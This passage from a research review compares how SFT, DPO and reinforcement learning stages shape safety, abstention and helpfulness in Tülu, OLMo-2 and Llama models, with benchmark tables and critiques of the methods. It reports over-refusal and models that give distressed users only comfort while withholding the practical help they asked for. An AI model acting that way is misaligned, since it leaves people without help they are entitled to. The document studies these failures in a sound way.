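The choice of SFT data had a larger effect than the whole DPO stage. Without the safety examples, the 8-billion-parameter SFT model's safety average fell from 93.1 to 74.7, while most other skills stayed about the same. Leaving out a set of real user conversations instead raised the average to 95.2. Lambert and colleagues also found that including contrasting examples of requests the model should refuse and requests it should answer helped prevent over-refusal.

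These averages probably overstate how safe the models would be against new attacks. The developers used all six safety benchmarks while building the models and had no unseen safety tests. Two of the six also come from the same collections as some of the training data, though Lambert and colleagues removed overlapping prompts.

Reinforcement learning changed the safety average less than DPO did. The 70-billion-parameter model's KL divergence from its DPO version stayed below 1 throughout this stage, and its safety average fell by only 0.7 points. Such a small change is unlikely to cause much forgetting, so this run is weak evidence about what longer or more aggressive reinforcement learning would do.

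### Abstention in the same checkpoints

Kirichenko and colleagues tested the two smaller Tülu series on AbstentionBench, along with Meta's Instruct versions of Llama 3.1, which had several rounds of SFT and DPO. The table shows abstention recall and, for the answerable questions, accuracy.

| Model | Recall, 8B | Accuracy, 8B | Recall, 70B | Accuracy, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 base | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
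| Tülu, after SFT | 0.43 | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| Tülu, after DPO | 0.53 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Tülu, after reinforcement learning | 0.51 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.74 |

Recall rose through SFT and DPO in most of the benchmark's six scenarios. The exception was questions whose context lacks a necessary detail, such as a mathematics problem with the figures removed. Recall on these questions fell sharply during SFT and ended below the base model's. They make up 12 of the benchmark's 30 datasets and subsets, which helps explain why the smaller model's average did not improve during SFT.

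Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that the SFT data contained too few such questions. SFT may also have trained the model to answer rather than abstain, because more than a third of the prompts were mathematics problems, presumably nearly all solvable. Some of the gains elsewhere may come from training on similar prompts. Tülu's training data included about 11,000 prompts from CoCoNot, a collection of requests that a model should not simply fulfill, and AbstentionBench takes seven of its subsets from the same collection.

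DPO raised average recall by 0.10 at both model sizes, but the same loss on the same pairs reduced safety under jailbreaks. The labels may again explain this. GPT-4o rated honesty on a scale where a confident wrong answer scored 1 out of 5 and "I don't know" scored 3, so abstaining could be preferred to inventing an answer.

This result seems to conflict with the controlled experiments on images and knowledge graphs, where SFT taught abstention better than DPO. But the SFT examples in those experiments were chosen to teach refusal, whereas Tülu's SFT data were mostly ordinary answers. The comparison with Llama 3.1 Instruct also suggests that the loss alone doesn't explain the result. The 8-billion-parameter Instruct model and the Tülu DPO model were both trained from the same base model with SFT and DPO, but their recall differs by 0.13, more than Tülu gained from its DPO stage.

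Abstention recall then fell by 0.02 and 0.01 during reinforcement learning. Kirichenko and colleagues attribute this to a reward that favors definite answers. Tülu's reward gave 10 points for a correct answer and none for anything else, so admitting ignorance earned no more than a wrong guess. The explanation is plausible, but errors by the AI judge could also produce drops this small.

Recall fell more in two models trained for long reasoning. It dropped from 0.66 in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct to 0.46 in DeepSeek R1 Distill, which started from that model, and from 0.71 in Qwen 2.5 32B to 0.43 in s1.1. Both reasoning models were trained with SFT on written reasoning, so reinforcement learning can't be the direct cause of these drops. Their reasoning often included doubts or mentions of a problem with the question, but the final answer was still definite.

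Kirichenko and colleagues also measured precision, the share of abstentions that were appropriate. Precision was close to 1 for most models on most datasets, but in the smaller Tülu series it fell on questions about recent events because the models also declined some questions they should have answered.

### Practical advice for people in distress

A third disposition shows a clearer difference between SFT and DPO. In *When Empathy Misses the Goal*, Ariel and Laban (2026) study what they call goal displacement, in which a model offers comfort instead of the help a user asked for. For example, someone who has lost a job and has two months of savings might ask what to do first, and the model might reply only that they should take time to process their feelings.

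Raters imagine deleting every purely supportive sentence from a response and judge whether a useful answer remains. The benchmark has 230 scenarios, divided by whether the user is distressed and whether a hard fact limits what they can do. When a user is distressed but faces no such limit, comfort is the right response and unrequested problem-solving counts as a failure.

Ariel and Laban ran the scenarios on three checkpoints of OLMo-2 7B, another model from the Allen Institute. Two AI judges scored the responses:

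| Scenario | Failure, base | After SFT | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distress and a hard limit | 52.3% | 52.3% | 13.8% |
| A hard limit only | 9.2% | 4.6% | 1.5% |
| Distress only | 91.4% | 31.4% | 34.3% |
| Neither | 13.8% | 13.8% | 0% |

The model in the first row failed on 34 of 65 scenarios before SFT, 34 after SFT and 9 after DPO. Ariel and Laban's statistical test comparing the model before and after SFT gave a p-value of 0.85, which implies that 14 scenarios went from failure to success and 14 went the other way. This suggests that SFT did affect the failure, contrary to their conclusion that SFT left it untouched. Some of these changes would occur by chance, because the models sampled their responses at random. The base model's output was also often incoherent, so it may have failed for different reasons than the SFT model did.

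The fall after DPO is too large to be chance, and it fits the proposal by Wang and colleagues that training against bad responses helps on unfamiliar prompts. Unlike SFT, preference pairs can show a model that comfort without advice is a poor answer. But when users wanted only comfort, DPO did not improve the responses. The model may have learned to give more practical advice in general rather than to recognize what each user needed.

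Two other model families changed in the same direction on the scenarios that combine distress with a hard limit:

| Models compared | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B, base and Instruct | 46.2% | 12.3% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct, versions 0.2 and 0.3 | 29.2% | 12.3% |

Neither pair shows that preference training caused the drop. The Qwen comparison covers all of that model's later training at once, and both Mistral models had already been trained as assistants.

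People also scored about 25 responses from each checkpoint and found failures in 24% of the OLMo-2 base model's responses, 32% of the SFT model's and 4% of the DPO model's. These percentages don't estimate overall failure rates, because Ariel and Laban chose the samples so that one AI judge had flagged about half of the responses from every checkpoint. The human scorers rejected nearly all of the judge's flags on the DPO model, so the judge probably did not exaggerate DPO's benefit.

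### Why Tülu's developers chose length-normalized DPO

Lambert and colleagues chose their preference objective by its average score across a broad set of benchmarks. They trained an early SFT model on UltraFeedback with four methods:

| Method | Settings tried | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | – | 55.7 |
| SimPO | 2 | 51.8 to 52.9 |
| PPO | 2 | 54.5 to 55.5 |
| DPO | 1 | 55.2 |
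| Length-normalized DPO | 6 | 46.8 to 57.3 |

Only length-normalized DPO, which was expected to reduce the bias toward long answers in preference data, improved on the starting model. But it also had the most runs. Its best score, 57.3, came after one pass through the data with β = 5, and it scored 53.4 after three passes with the same β and learning rate. Ordinary DPO had only one run, of three passes, so the comparison doesn't show that length normalization caused the gain.

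SimPO's poor result conflicts with the much wider search by Ahrabian and colleagues, where SimPO slightly outscored DPO. Length-normalized DPO could do well in both studies, but neither study selected an objective by how well refusals or abstention survive distribution shift.

Lambert and colleagues chose DPO over PPO because it required less compute. In a later comparison on the same prompts, PPO scored slightly lower than DPO and took about 28 hours on two machines, while DPO took about 4 hours on one. They acknowledge that more tuning might have improved PPO.

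They also avoided keeping the reference model in memory during DPO. Its probabilities for a fixed dataset never change, so they computed them once and stored them. This removes much of the practical advantage of reference-free objectives such as SimPO and CPO.
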